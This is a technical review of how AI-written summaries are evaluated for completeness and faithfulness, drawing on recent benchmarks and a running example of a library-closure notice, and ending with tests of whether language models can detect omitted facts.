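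Selecting summaries this way is enough to produce a negative correlation. If someone rolls two dice many times and keeps only the rolls with at least one six, any number below six on one die guarantees a six on the other, even though the dice are independent. The researchers also excluded summaries with perfect scores on both measures, the clearest cases without a trade-off. The correlation of −0.04 is probably closer to the truth for this dataset, and it suggests that a summariser can often improve one score without hurting the other.

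### Finding missing statements without a reference

FineSurE needs a human-written list of key facts or a reference summary. The three methods in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) instead compare a text directly with its sources. They are designed for answers to a user's question, but would also work on a summary if someone supplied a question, such as "What should residents know about the library closure?"

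Each method produces a set of relevant source statements that the text covers, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{in}}$, and a set that it lacks, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}$. The score is

$$S = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_{\text{in}}|}{|\mathcal{A}_{\text{in}}| + |\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}|}$$

This is FineSurE's completeness with a list that the program builds from the sources.

The first method builds a graph. An LLM splits the sources and the answer into atomic statements, replaces pronouns with names, and rates each source statement's relevance to the question from 1 to 5. A 3 means a long answer could include the statement, and a 5 means any valid answer must. The program drops source statements rated below 3.5. The LLM then checks pairs of statements for entailment, and each entailment becomes an arrow in the graph. Statements that entail each other count as one. A source statement is covered if a path of arrows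 leads to it from any statement in the answer.

The graph can also show the smallest set of additions that would make the answer complete. If an answer lacks both "The council voted 6–3 for closure" and "Most of the votes were for closure", adding the first is enough because it entails the second.

The drawback is cost. The LLM checks each answer statement against each source statement in both directions, and each source statement against every other. With $r$ statements in the answer and $c$ in the sources, the number of checks is

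$$2rc + c(c - 1)$$

Comparing summary B, which has three statements, with a notice that has seven takes 84 checks. Comparing a 40-statement summary with a council pack that has 2,000 relevant statements takes more than four million. The LLM also checks each pair separately. If a summary gave the closure, the distance and the lost bus, none of those statements would entail F6 on its own, so the graph would show F6 as missing even if the list included it.

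In the second method, an LLM writes questions about the facts in the sources and the answer, drops irrelevant ones, and answers the rest from each text separately. It then compares only answers to the same question, which needs far fewer checks. This method could catch B's missing condition. Asked what closure will save, the LLM would answer "£90,000 a year" from B and "£90,000 a year, provided that the site is sold by December" from the notice. The notice's answer entails B's but not the reverse, so B doesn't cover it. The omission of F6 is harder to catch because the LLM has to think of asking about residents without a car, and only C would prompt it to, since A and B omit F6.

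The third method gives an LLM the question, the sources and the answer in a single prompt, and the LLM directly lists the covered and missing statements.

### Why the simple prompt did well

Dejl and colleagues tested each method with five open-weight LLMs on texts that contradict each other. One dataset, WikiContradict, contains pairs of Wikipedia passages that disagree and 1,200 answers that people labelled as reflecting both passages, one or neither. In one pair, the first passage states that Microsoft Office 2013 does not work on Windows Server 2022, and the second states that it does. An answer that gives only one side is incomplete. The researchers also took a random sample of 500 sets of synthetic texts from the other dataset, ConflictBank. In each set, one text states a true fact and three support a false alternative.

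The graph method did worst with every LLM on both datasets. The single prompt had the best average result, matching the labels 85% of the time with Llama 4. The question method's best result was 81%, but its results varied less between LLMs, and it beat the single prompt on ConflictBank with three of the five LLMs.

The researchers also checked the lists for 50 WikiContradict answers, without knowing which method had produced each list. They counted a list as correct only if it had no errors.

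| Method | Fully correct outputs | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 48% | Covered statements marked as missing, or the reverse |
| Questions | 66% | Missed or duplicated statements |
| Single prompt | 88% | Few, mostly wrong labels and missed statements |

The single prompt probably performed best because the LLM could read everything in context, while the longer procedures carried errors from one step to the next. In the graph method, for example, a statement wrongly dropped as irrelevant is never restored. But on the longer texts in ConflictBank, the single prompt sometimes failed to match equivalent statements with different wording.

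The tests also suited it, because each involved a direct contradiction and the question was about that contradiction. An ordinary summary omits many things that contradict nothing and that nobody has asked about. Open-ended prompts for rating a summary have failed on clinical notes, where omissions are of this kind.

The scoring was also lenient. If an answer reflected one of two WikiContradict passages, any score between 0 and 1 counted as correct. For the answer about Microsoft Office, the single prompt found one covered statement and two missing ones, a score of 1/3. The question method listed five missing statements, two of them about a different operating system. Both results counted as correct. The test therefore shows that the methods can usually detect that something is missing, but the check of 50 answers is the only evidence about whether they correctly identify what is missing.

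To save computing costs, Dejl and colleagues also had an LLM summarise the background texts before scoring. They instructed it to include any information that might bear on the question, even indirectly, but anything it left out could not be counted as an omission later.

### Key facts for different kinds of text

In the methods so far, a reference writer or a question determines what is important. Min and colleagues instead defined categories of key facts for six kinds of text, based on the kinds of information that recurred in human-written summaries. Booking conversations had no such summaries, so for those they used labels that people had given to the details.

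| Kind of text | Categories of key facts |
|---|---|
| News | Main topic, background, immediate impact, future implications, public statements, official statements, counterarguments |
| Meetings | Opinions, decisions, proposals, reports, factual information |
| Interviews | Background, main arguments, supporting examples, counterarguments, conclusions |
| Medical papers | Findings, experiments, disease descriptions, treatment, prevention |
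| Government reports | Recommendations, governance, regulation, evaluations, financial information |
| Booking conversations | Requests, suggestions, general information, location, price, time, confirmation |

GPT-4o extracted facts from each source and sorted them into the categories. Three LLMs then voted on whether each fact was useful, accurate and in the right category.

Two postgraduate students in language processing compared these lists with lists from a general-purpose method. They preferred the new lists about three-quarters of the time, though their choices agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.47). The preference was strongest for medical papers (90%) and weakest for meetings (62%). About a third of the facts on the new lists were not on the general-purpose ones, so changing the extraction instructions changed a good part of what counts as an omission.

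F6 fits naturally under "immediate impact" if the library notice is treated as news, but it has no obvious category if the notice is treated as the record of a meeting. Neither set of categories includes one for conditions.

A suitable category helps only if GPT-4o proposes the fact, and the extraction prompt makes that less likely. The prompt tells GPT-4o to state consequences as separate sentences, but it also includes the rule "Do not combine related details, even implicitly", and F6 combines three related details. Linking words such as "but" and "because" are also banned. The resulting list would probably omit the "provided that" linking the saving to the sale, as QAPyramid's questions might.

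### Completeness across models

Min and colleagues used the lists to score eight models on 150 English sources, and seven of those models on Chinese translations of the same sources. The table shows the six LLMs. The other two models, which are older and smaller, did much worse.

| Model | Faithfulness (English) | Completeness (English) | Completeness (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2% | 54.8% | 53.6% |
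| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0% | 50.9% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.1% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 39.2% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.0% | 37.1% | 32.2% |

The models' faithfulness scores were within 6 points of each other, but their completeness scores differed by 18 points in English and 29 in Chinese. Gemma was slightly more faithful than Gemini but conveyed about a third fewer key facts. Comparing these models only on faithfulness would miss the largest difference between them.

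In English, the LLMs covered the categories fairly evenly in news and meetings, the two kinds of text the researchers examined in detail. Coverage was less even in Chinese, with a large gap between main topics and counterarguments in news. However, annotators read the Chinese summaries in English translation, so translation may explain some of the differences between the languages.

The absolute figures mean less than the differences. The prompt only instructed the models to summarise the text, without specifying a length or list of categories. Medical papers had about 24 key facts each, and their English summaries averaged 60 words, or 2.5 words per fact. Booking conversations had about 12 facts and summaries of 108 words, or 9 words per fact. The three commercial models conveyed 40% of the facts in medical papers and 72% of those in booking conversations. Much of that gap must come from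 the difference in words per fact, since 60 words are too few to convey 24 facts.

The three annotators agreed closely on the matching, with an alpha of 0.79, but each of them saw Llama 3.1's verdict on every fact and the reason it gave. Min and colleagues avoided this kind of help when annotators checked faithfulness, because it had led people to accept a model's mistakes in an earlier dataset. They considered it safe for matching, which is simpler. That seems reasonable for stated facts, but less so for facts that a reader has to infer from the summary.

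### Importance weights

A plain completeness score treats the lost bus and the closure itself as equally important if both are on the list. The obvious remedy is to give each fact $k$ a weight $w_k$:

$$\text{weighted completeness} = \frac{\sum_{k \text{ conveyed}} w_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

*Beyond Precision* (2026) also factors importance into recall, for long answers to questions. Pyramid weights similarly reflect how many writers included a fact in their summaries, but weights can also reflect how much each fact matters to one particular reader. The weights in the next table are invented and add up to 12 for each reader.

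| Reader | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance officer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| Resident without a car | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4/12 | 5/12 | 8/12 |

The resident's weights correctly put C well ahead, but the finance officer's weights put B ahead, even though B is the only summary that would mislead the officer. Raising the weight of F4 lowers B's score, but B will always score more than A because it still gets credit for F3. Any score that adds up separate facts has this problem. One solution is to credit F3 only if the summary also conveys F4 or makes clear that the saving is uncertain. B would then fall to 4/12, level with A.

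To avoid deciding which facts matter, some methods count the accurate facts in a text and divide by a target number, $K$, capping the score at 1. If $K$ is 3, B gets full marks. So would a summary that reported the repair bill, the distance to the next library and the month the bus stopped, but didn't mention the closure. Dejl and colleagues object that such a score can't show what is missing.

### Granularity

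Dividing a piece of content into more facts implicitly gives it more weight in the score. If F1 is split into three facts (the council voted to close the library, the vote was 6–3, and the closure is in June), the list grows from six facts to eight, and A's completeness rises from 2/6 to 4/8 even though the summary hasn't changed.

Dejl and colleagues saw a similar effect when they scored LLMs' answers to 500 questions from Reddit against three web pages each. The most complete model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the single prompt. The least complete, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 0.66 and 0.73. The researchers think the question method gave lower scores because it divides the sources into more facts. Changing the method moved gpt-oss-120b's score by 0.12, which is more than the gap between the two models under either method, so a completeness score of 70% means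 little without the list of facts behind it.

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) organises the key facts of book-length texts in a tree and reports recall separately for each level. This is more informative because extra low-level details can't make up for missing higher-level facts in the scores. A tree could suit F6 well, since a conclusion about residents would sit above the distance and the lost bus. If someone had put F6 in the tree, a summary that gave only those two details would lose recall at the higher level.

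### Lists written by models

When a model writes the list of key facts, it may leave out the same things it leaves out of summaries. If GPT-4o tends to omit conditions, its list may lack them too, and its summaries will look more complete than they are.

In the benchmark by Min and colleagues, GPT-4o extracted the key facts, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 checked them. All three were also among the models being scored, but the results suggest that their role in building the lists did not strongly favour their own summaries. Gemini and Qwen neither extracted nor checked the facts, yet Gemini was the most complete in both languages, ahead of GPT-4o, and Qwen beat Llama by a wide margin. In the study by Dejl and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b's answers got the highest completeness ratings from both gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same family, and Llama 4, which is from a different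 developer.

So there is little evidence that writing the list gives a model much advantage over other models. But if all the models overlooked the same facts, every model's score would rise and the ranking would stay the same. Having several models check the list doesn't solve this, because the checkers in the benchmark, like those in UniSumEval, could remove facts but not add them.

A model can also be biased when it scores its own summaries. Min and colleagues compared each model's scores for its own summaries with the scores that other models gave them, averaging faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than the others did, and Llama 3.1 rated its own less favourably. Using a different model as the judge would avoid this bias, but it wouldn't add any missing facts to the list.

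A direct test of shared blind spots would compare machine-written lists with lists from people who had read the sources without seeing any model's list. Researchers could score the same summaries against both kinds of list and look at the facts that appear only on the human ones. If the models' summaries convey those facts much less often than the facts on both lists, scores based on machine-written lists are too high. The test would need several human lists per source, since people also disagree about which facts are key.

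## Why faithfulness scores miss omissions and penalise inference

A faithfulness score is computed from only the source and the summary, without a list of key facts. This makes it much easier to compute than completeness, but it also means the score doesn't reflect what the summary left out. Strict checkers also reject sentences that the source supports only indirectly, so adding F6 (residents without a car lose practical access to a library) can lower a summary's score.

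### How checkers compute faithfulness

Most checkers split the summary into sentences or atomic facts and check each one against the source. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) sorts these methods into three groups. Entailment methods use a trained model to decide whether the source entails the statement. Question-answering methods turn the statement into a question, answer it from the source, and compare that answer with the summary. LLM-judge methods give an LLM both texts and ask it for a verdict.

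The score is often the share of statements that pass. *PrefixNLI* (2025) computes it with MiniCheck, an entailment model that compares each summary sentence with the whole source and answers yes or no:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{|\{s \in S : D \text{ entails } s\}|}{|S|}$$

Here $D$ is the source and $S$ is the set of sentences in the summary.

Under a stricter rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, so a summary with one error in three sentences scores 0 instead of 0.67. Most benchmarks assume their human annotators followed the stricter rule, but *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that people often don't. Five LLM judges rated every sentence in four benchmarks where people had given each summary a single verdict. For all five judges, the average of the sentence ratings matched the human verdicts better than the strict rule did on two of the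 benchmarks. On the other two, this was true for three of the five judges.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one wrong rejection fails a summary under the strict rule. So the researchers also checked by hand 78 sentences that all five judges had rejected in summaries people had called faithful, and 61 were real errors. A person giving one verdict on summary B could therefore easily call it faithful, since two of its three sentences are fine. Developers use such verdicts to test checkers and sometimes to train models.

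### Perfect scores for nearly empty summaries

If the entire summary of the library notice is "A bus was withdrawn in March", its faithfulness is 1/1 and its completeness is 0/6. Adding the council's vote would not raise the faithfulness score. Cutting a sentence that the checker rejects raises the score if at least one other sentence passes.

An answer can even score well with no content. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a refusal that makes no claims as a correct answer to a long-form question. Vectara, a company that ranks LLMs by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, leaves refusals out of that rate and separately reports how often each model answered. It also reports the average summary length, but not what the summaries omit. Its prompt limits a summary to 20% of the source's length,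 which is 12 words for the notice. The notice's opening sentence has 11 words and is faithful, so it should get a perfect score as a summary on its own.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, warns that a model can score well on such a measure by ignoring what the user asked for. LLM judges therefore disqualify answers that don't address the request. In the benchmark's first version, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), disqualifying them lowered scores by only 1% to 5%. The check is sensible but lenient. Summary A would probably pass despite lacking four of the six key facts, because it addresses a request for a summary.

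### The library summaries

Both sentences of summary A come straight from the notice, so A scores 2/2. B scores 2/3 because the notice makes the saving conditional on a sale, so "Closure will save £90,000 a year" doesn't follow from it. C's last sentence is F6, which is an inference, so C scores 2/3 under strict entailment and 3/3 under the relaxed definition, which allows reasonable inferences.

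Min and colleagues gave their annotators even more lenient rules. A summary sentence is consistent with the source even if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details, and reasonable implications count as consistent if the original meaning supports them. Under these rules, an annotator who regards the December condition as a detail would mark B as consistent.

| Summary | Strict entailment | Reasonable inferences pass | Omitted details pass too | Completeness |
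|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/6 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/6 |
| C | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/6 |

Under the strict rule, B and C get the same faithfulness and completeness scores, even though B misleads the reader and C gives useful information. They also tie under the most lenient rule, and only the middle rule gives them different scores.

A question-answering checker could rank B and C in the wrong order. If the question is how much closure will save each year, a program that extracts short answers would return "£90,000" from both the notice and B, so B would pass. If the question is who will have no practical way to reach a library, the program would find no answer in the notice, so C would fail. B would then score 3/3 and C 2/3.

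### Circumstantial inference

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for a plausible statement that has circumstantial but not direct evidence in the conversation. In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about which of them will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", though nobody in the dialogue says he is. The researchers point out that speakers leave out what they both already know, so a summariser has to infer some of it for an outsider.

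Another of their examples is less convincing. Peyton wants a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." In the summary, Peyton is Cameron's daughter, but people also call their spouses "honey".

Two professional fact-checkers marked unsupported passages in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, and a linguist on the research team sorted the passages by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries had at least one such passage. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the two LLMs' errors and 1% of those made by BART, an older model, but these shares don't show how often the LLMs drew inferences. The fact-checkers were also told not to mark common knowledge or logical inferences, so the count probably excludes the safest inferences.

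Detectors available at the time did badly. They were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones, for which guessing gives 50%. On the LLMs' summaries, four entailment and question-answering methods scored between 40% and 50%, and asking ChatGPT for a yes-or-no verdict gave 60% to 62%. The best method used a separate prompt for each type of error and then double-checked the passages it found. It reached 70% and was notably better at finding circumstantial inferences.

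### Newer measurements

GPT-4 and Alpaca are long out of date. The closest newer data come from Ding and colleagues, who labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models, including GPT-5.

| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | 13% |
| Out-dependent (true only with outside knowledge) | 9% |
| Unfaithful | 15% |

A checker that rejected both of the last two groups would reject out-dependent sentences about 38% of the time. This matches the 2024 figure, but probably by coincidence, because the categories differ. For example, working out the year of the 46th Booker Prize depends on outside knowledge but isn't circumstantial.

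Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, while 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. GPT-5 evidently went beyond the passage fairly often, despite the prompt's instruction to stick to it.

Detection has improved too. On the clearly faithful and unfaithful sentences, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 83.6% when it could consult the web pages that the annotators had used, while MiniCheck scored 60.8%. But the LLM detectors mostly labelled out-dependent sentences as faithful. They are therefore poor at finding such sentences, and a current LLM judge may accept F6 unless its instructions forbid inference. How heavily a faithfulness score penalises inference thus depends a lot on the judge and the prompt.

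### Ambiguous judgements

Some disagreements about faithfulness arise because the sentence being checked is ambiguous, not because someone checked it carelessly. Koupaee and colleagues sort 16 types of ambiguity into problems of implicit reasoning, meaning and context, with a further group for the rest. The four types in the implicit reasoning group differ mainly in what the summariser had to add to the source.

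| Type | What the conclusion rests on | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The source alone | A street festival takes place on 2 and 3 February | Some streets will be closed on those days |
| Common-sense inference | The source and a widely accepted idea | A festival expects over 50,000 visitors | It will significantly boost local business |
| Value-based inference | The source and a moral or social value | A chief executive mocks a rival's phone | Many people thought this unprofessional |
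| Other | A less traceable mix of information and experience | Shares rise 2% after an optimistic forecast | Investors remain cautious |

An inference counts as ambiguous only if it makes the sentence noticeably harder to check. F6 would probably be a common-sense inference.

Professional linguists applied the scheme to 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found 131 (17%) ambiguous. Implicit reasoning accounted for 29% of the ambiguous sentences, or about 5% of all sentences. Context problems accounted for 34% of the ambiguous sentences. They include "decontextualization", in which a summary removes an important qualification, as B does.

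The linguists did not agree well on which sentences were ambiguous. Their kappa was about 0.40 at first and rose to 0.73 only after two experts had reviewed every case. Adding an "ambiguous" label therefore replaces some of the original disagreement with disagreement about when the label applies.

Setting the ambiguous sentences aside improved the agreement between human labels and every automatic checker the researchers tested. One of these was their own system, MADISSE, in which several copies of an LLM debate whether a summary is faithful, after half have been told to believe it is and half that it isn't. With Llama 3 70B, the debate raised balanced accuracy on the meeting summaries from 68.2% to 75.1%, but it also caused more false alarms. The researchers suspect this is partly because some debaters objected to superficial faults such as "omission of details". A checker that reacts to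 omissions is therefore rated lower as a faithfulness checker.

The best automatic method for finding the ambiguous sentences used the arguments from the debates and reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%. Even perfect detection would not distinguish the library summaries, because all three score 2/2 if the last sentences of both B and C count as ambiguous.

### Does training for faithfulness discourage inference?

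Suppose a developer trains a model with a reward of 1 if every claim in its answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. If each claim passes independently with probability $p$, an answer with $n$ claims has an expected reward of $p^n$. At $p = 0.95$, that is 0.49 for an answer with 14 claims and 0.74 for one with 6, so the model would learn to write less. Inferences are the riskiest claims to include, because a strict judge is more likely to reject them. If F6 has an even chance of passing, including it halves the expected reward.

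Wang and colleagues used a reward of this kind, with small deductions for thin or badly formatted answers. They told the judge to "be extremely strict", to use no world knowledge, and to treat a sentence as unsupported unless a clear excerpt from the source backed it, so F6 would fail.

Researchers trained MiMo-7B, a small open model, and tested it on questions about supplied documents. The share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 35.0% to 82.3%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. Based on the share of claims that the judge accepted, unsupported claims fell from about 2.1 per answer to 0.3, and supported ones from about 12.1 to 5.9. The model therefore lost more than three supported claims for every unsupported one it avoided. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training, its answers got longer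 but less accurate.

This is good evidence that strict training can cut useful content. It doesn't show that the lost claims were inferences, because the researchers only counted claims.

By contrast, rewarding only factual precision in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) raised precision by 24.7 percentage points and also increased the number of supported facts. The trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant. But the study rewarded general factual accuracy, not agreement with a supplied document, so a model could add easy facts that any checker would accept. A summariser limited to a short source can add fewer of these.

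In their 2026 comparison of human and machine summaries, Liu and colleagues also found that the human ones were both more informative and more faithful, so the two goals don't have to conflict. The human summaries' lead in factual reliability grew when the checking used outside knowledge. Checking against the source alone may therefore undercount true content that people add, though the result doesn't show how much of that content is inference.

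Vectara's ranking removes the question, because its prompt includes the instruction "Do not infer." A summary that includes F6 breaks that instruction, so it is fair to mark it down. But the ranking can't show which models draw good conclusions. When Gemini 3 Pro was new, it had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and several other reasoning models were above 10%. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Some of that difference could be reasonable inference, but a single rate can't separate inferences from errors.

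A strict reward probably discourages stated inferences, but none of these studies tests this directly. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a strict judge and one with a judge that accepts reasonable inferences, and count the conclusions in their summaries. Zeweniuk and colleagues, who found that models reproduce few of the conclusions people write, already have a method for labelling conclusions.

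### When a conclusion should stay out

A strict rule is easier to defend in medicine and law. Ferracane and colleagues give the example of a doctor and a patient discussing blood sugar. A summary that infers diabetes is much riskier than one that infers who is whose son. Once the word is in the patient's notes, the next doctor may mistake it for an actual diagnosis. Similarly, a summary of a court judgment that adds a conclusion the judge never reached misreports the decision.

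A rule that allows good inferences will also allow some bad ones, such as the unsupported broad claims that Peters and Chin-Yee found in LLM summaries of research.

How strict to be depends on what a mistake costs. If a correct inference does the reader a benefit $b$ and a wrong one does harm $h$, stating an inference that has probability $p$ of being right is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{h}{h + b}$$

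If a wrong statement about library access does about as much harm as a right one does good, F6 is worth including when it is more likely true than not. If wrongly recording diabetes does 19 times as much harm as correctly recording it does good, the diagnosis is worth including only when it is more than 95% likely to be true.

Leaving out a conclusion works best when the summary keeps the evidence for it. A doctor who sees the blood sugar readings can draw the conclusion from them. If the summary omits the readings too, the reader has neither the conclusion nor the evidence, but a strict faithfulness score would be just as high.

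### Possible remedies

One remedy is to grade support instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) notes that the binary verdict of an early entailment checker can't distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. *FaithBench* (2024) added the labels "questionable" and "benign" for grey areas. "Benign" covers unsupported content that a reader would accept because common sense or logic backs it up. Ding and colleagues found these definitions too vague to apply consistently, so they tied their own labels to entailment.

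The schemes would treat the last sentences of B and C quite differently.

| Scheme | B: the saving without its condition | C: residents without a car |
|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Ferracane and colleagues | Logical error (missed detail) | Circumstantial inference, or no error |
| Koupaee and colleagues | Ambiguous (decontextualization) | Ambiguous (common-sense inference) |
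| Ding and colleagues | Fabricated | Out-dependent |

The sentence copied from the notice meets the definition of "fabricated", harsh as the word is, because neither the notice nor outside knowledge establishes that the saving will happen. Ding and colleagues rank out-dependent sentences above fabricated ones, so their scheme correctly puts C ahead of B.

Grades also make it easier to divide the work between machines and people. GPT-5, when given the web pages, labels over 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those are hallucinations. A user can accept these sentences and leave people to check the rest, which contain the inferences.

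Another remedy is for the summary to mark inferences as inferences. C could end: "With the nearest other library four miles away and the bus withdrawn, residents without a car may struggle to reach one." This takes eight more words than C's version, but readers can see what the conclusion rests on and reject it if they know of another bus. A strict judge may also be more willing to accept "may struggle". Similarly, a medical summary could give the readings and add that nobody in the conversation mentioned a diagnosis. The benefit is plausible but unproven, because none of these studies tests how readers or checkers respond to marked inferences.

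The simplest remedy is to report completeness next to faithfulness, which shows how much the one-sentence summary about the bus omits. Both measures also matter in training. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained with a reward for covering the points on a checklist. Their answers became more complete but also longer, with more unnecessary or false content. On one medical benchmark, they beat the original model's answers in only 10.6% of comparisons. After the researchers also rewarded the model for making each part of the answer necessary and correct, the win rate rose to 68.0%, with similar checklist coverage.

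*SCOPE* (2025) uses a measure that checks whether the input entails the text and whether the text entails each input fact, then takes the lowest value as the score. This works for turning a table of data into sentences, where the text should convey every fact. Taking the lowest value across every fact in a long source would give almost any summary a score near zero.

B and C both score 2/3 and 3/6 under the strict rule, so reporting both scores doesn't separate them. A report would also have to show which sentence failed in each and why: B's left out a condition, and C's drew a conclusion.

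## Can models detect what is missing

A reader can check summary B for errors by comparing each of its three sentences with the library notice, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare. B reads smoothly, and nothing in it shows where the December condition (F4) should be.

Scoring methods such as FineSurE detect omissions by checking a summary against a list of key facts. A clinic or newsroom that checks its summaries every day usually has no such list, so the simplest option is to give an LLM the source and the summary and ask whether anything is missing. Models are much worse at this than at finding errors, although the gap depends on the model and the wording of the question.

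### Deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested about the simplest form of the task. They took poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, and deleted about a tenth of the lines from each. They gave 14 models both the original and the shortened text and asked them to list the missing lines. The originals averaged only 2,700 tokens, and a short program that compares two files line by line would get every answer right.

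The score was F1, which penalises a model for overlooking missing lines and for listing lines that aren't missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, averaging 71.2 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 42.0. On the code changes, no model scored above 40.

Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding inserted lines from the Harry Potter books. They scored close to 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes, compared with 30 to 74 on poems and 29 to 36 on code changes when finding deleted lines. The comparison is a little unfair, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a piece of code even without the original. Inserting plausible lines of verse into the poems would have made it fairer.

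Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because it compares a query with a key for every token in the input. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line has no keys in the edited version. To test this, they put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

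This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task easier for any kind of reader. Nobody can put markers in a real summary without already knowing what it lacks.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think this is because scattered gaps keep interrupting a model as it reproduces the text, but some of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists five others. If 50 lines are missing, its F1 is 2 × 40 / (50 + 45), or 0.84. If 10 are missing, it is 2 × 8 / (10 + 13), or 0.70.

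Results for newer models are sparse. In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the task on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and several others, using legal contracts, code changes and school maths problems. GPT-5.2 scored highest in most settings. Reasoning before answering consistently improved GPT-5.2's scores on contracts, but mostly didn't help Gemini.

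Tong and colleagues were mainly interested in damaged text, such as scanned documents with stray spaces inside words. The three named models' performance fell as the spaces broke up more words, then partly recovered when a space separated every letter. It dropped more for deleted lines than for inserted ones, so a badly scanned source could make omissions particularly hard to find.

A model that can run code could solve the original AbsenceBench task by comparing files. That wouldn't work for a summary, because a summary rewords what it keeps and deliberately leaves out most of the rest. AbsenceBench counts every deleted line as missing, so a model never has to judge whether a line is important. The benchmark also has no equivalent of F6, because every correct answer is a line from the original document.

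### Clinical notes with one fact removed

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026). The study is the most thorough test so far of whether LLM judges can find these omissions. Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, and the researchers designed one of the two methods the study recommends. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all of the judgements.

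A test like this needs notes that are known to lack a particular fact. The researchers first considered using clinicians' own notes as the standard, but all 98 they compared with the transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind.

They therefore built a standard from the transcripts, which came from simulated consultations. An LLM listed the facts that a complete note should contain, without seeing any note, and supported each fact with a quotation of at most 25 words. Three more LLM calls checked each list for unsupported facts, for trivial or missing ones, and for information from outside the transcript. The researchers then repaired the clinicians' notes to match the lists. These repaired notes are the "clean" notes, and each flawed copy has one fact removed, added or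 altered.

Two LLMs from different developers used a written rubric to grade the severity of each omission as critical, supporting or peripheral. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.66, whereas two models that graded without written guidance barely agreed (0.18). Where the two LLMs using the rubric differed, the benchmark uses the lower grade.

The researchers also recorded how much of the removed fact remained elsewhere in the note. For example, a longer summary of the library notice might give the December condition next to the saving and again in its last paragraph. Removing the first mention could leave three different amounts of that information in the summary.

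| Surviving trace | What is left in the summary | Notes in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | Nothing about a sale | 150 |
| Fragment | "The site is for sale" | 86 |
| Restatement | "If the site has not sold by December, there will be no saving" | 57 |

Facts were hard to remove completely. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts at complete removal failed a check by other models, mostly because the note still mentioned the fact or no longer read naturally.

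### Comparing two notes and judging one

Fox and colleagues scored the judges in two ways. Paired discrimination measures whether a judge gives a flawed note a lower score than its clean version, with ties counting half:

$$\text{paired discrimination} = \frac{N_{\text{lower}} + \frac{1}{2} N_{\text{tied}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and guessing gives 0.5. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585.

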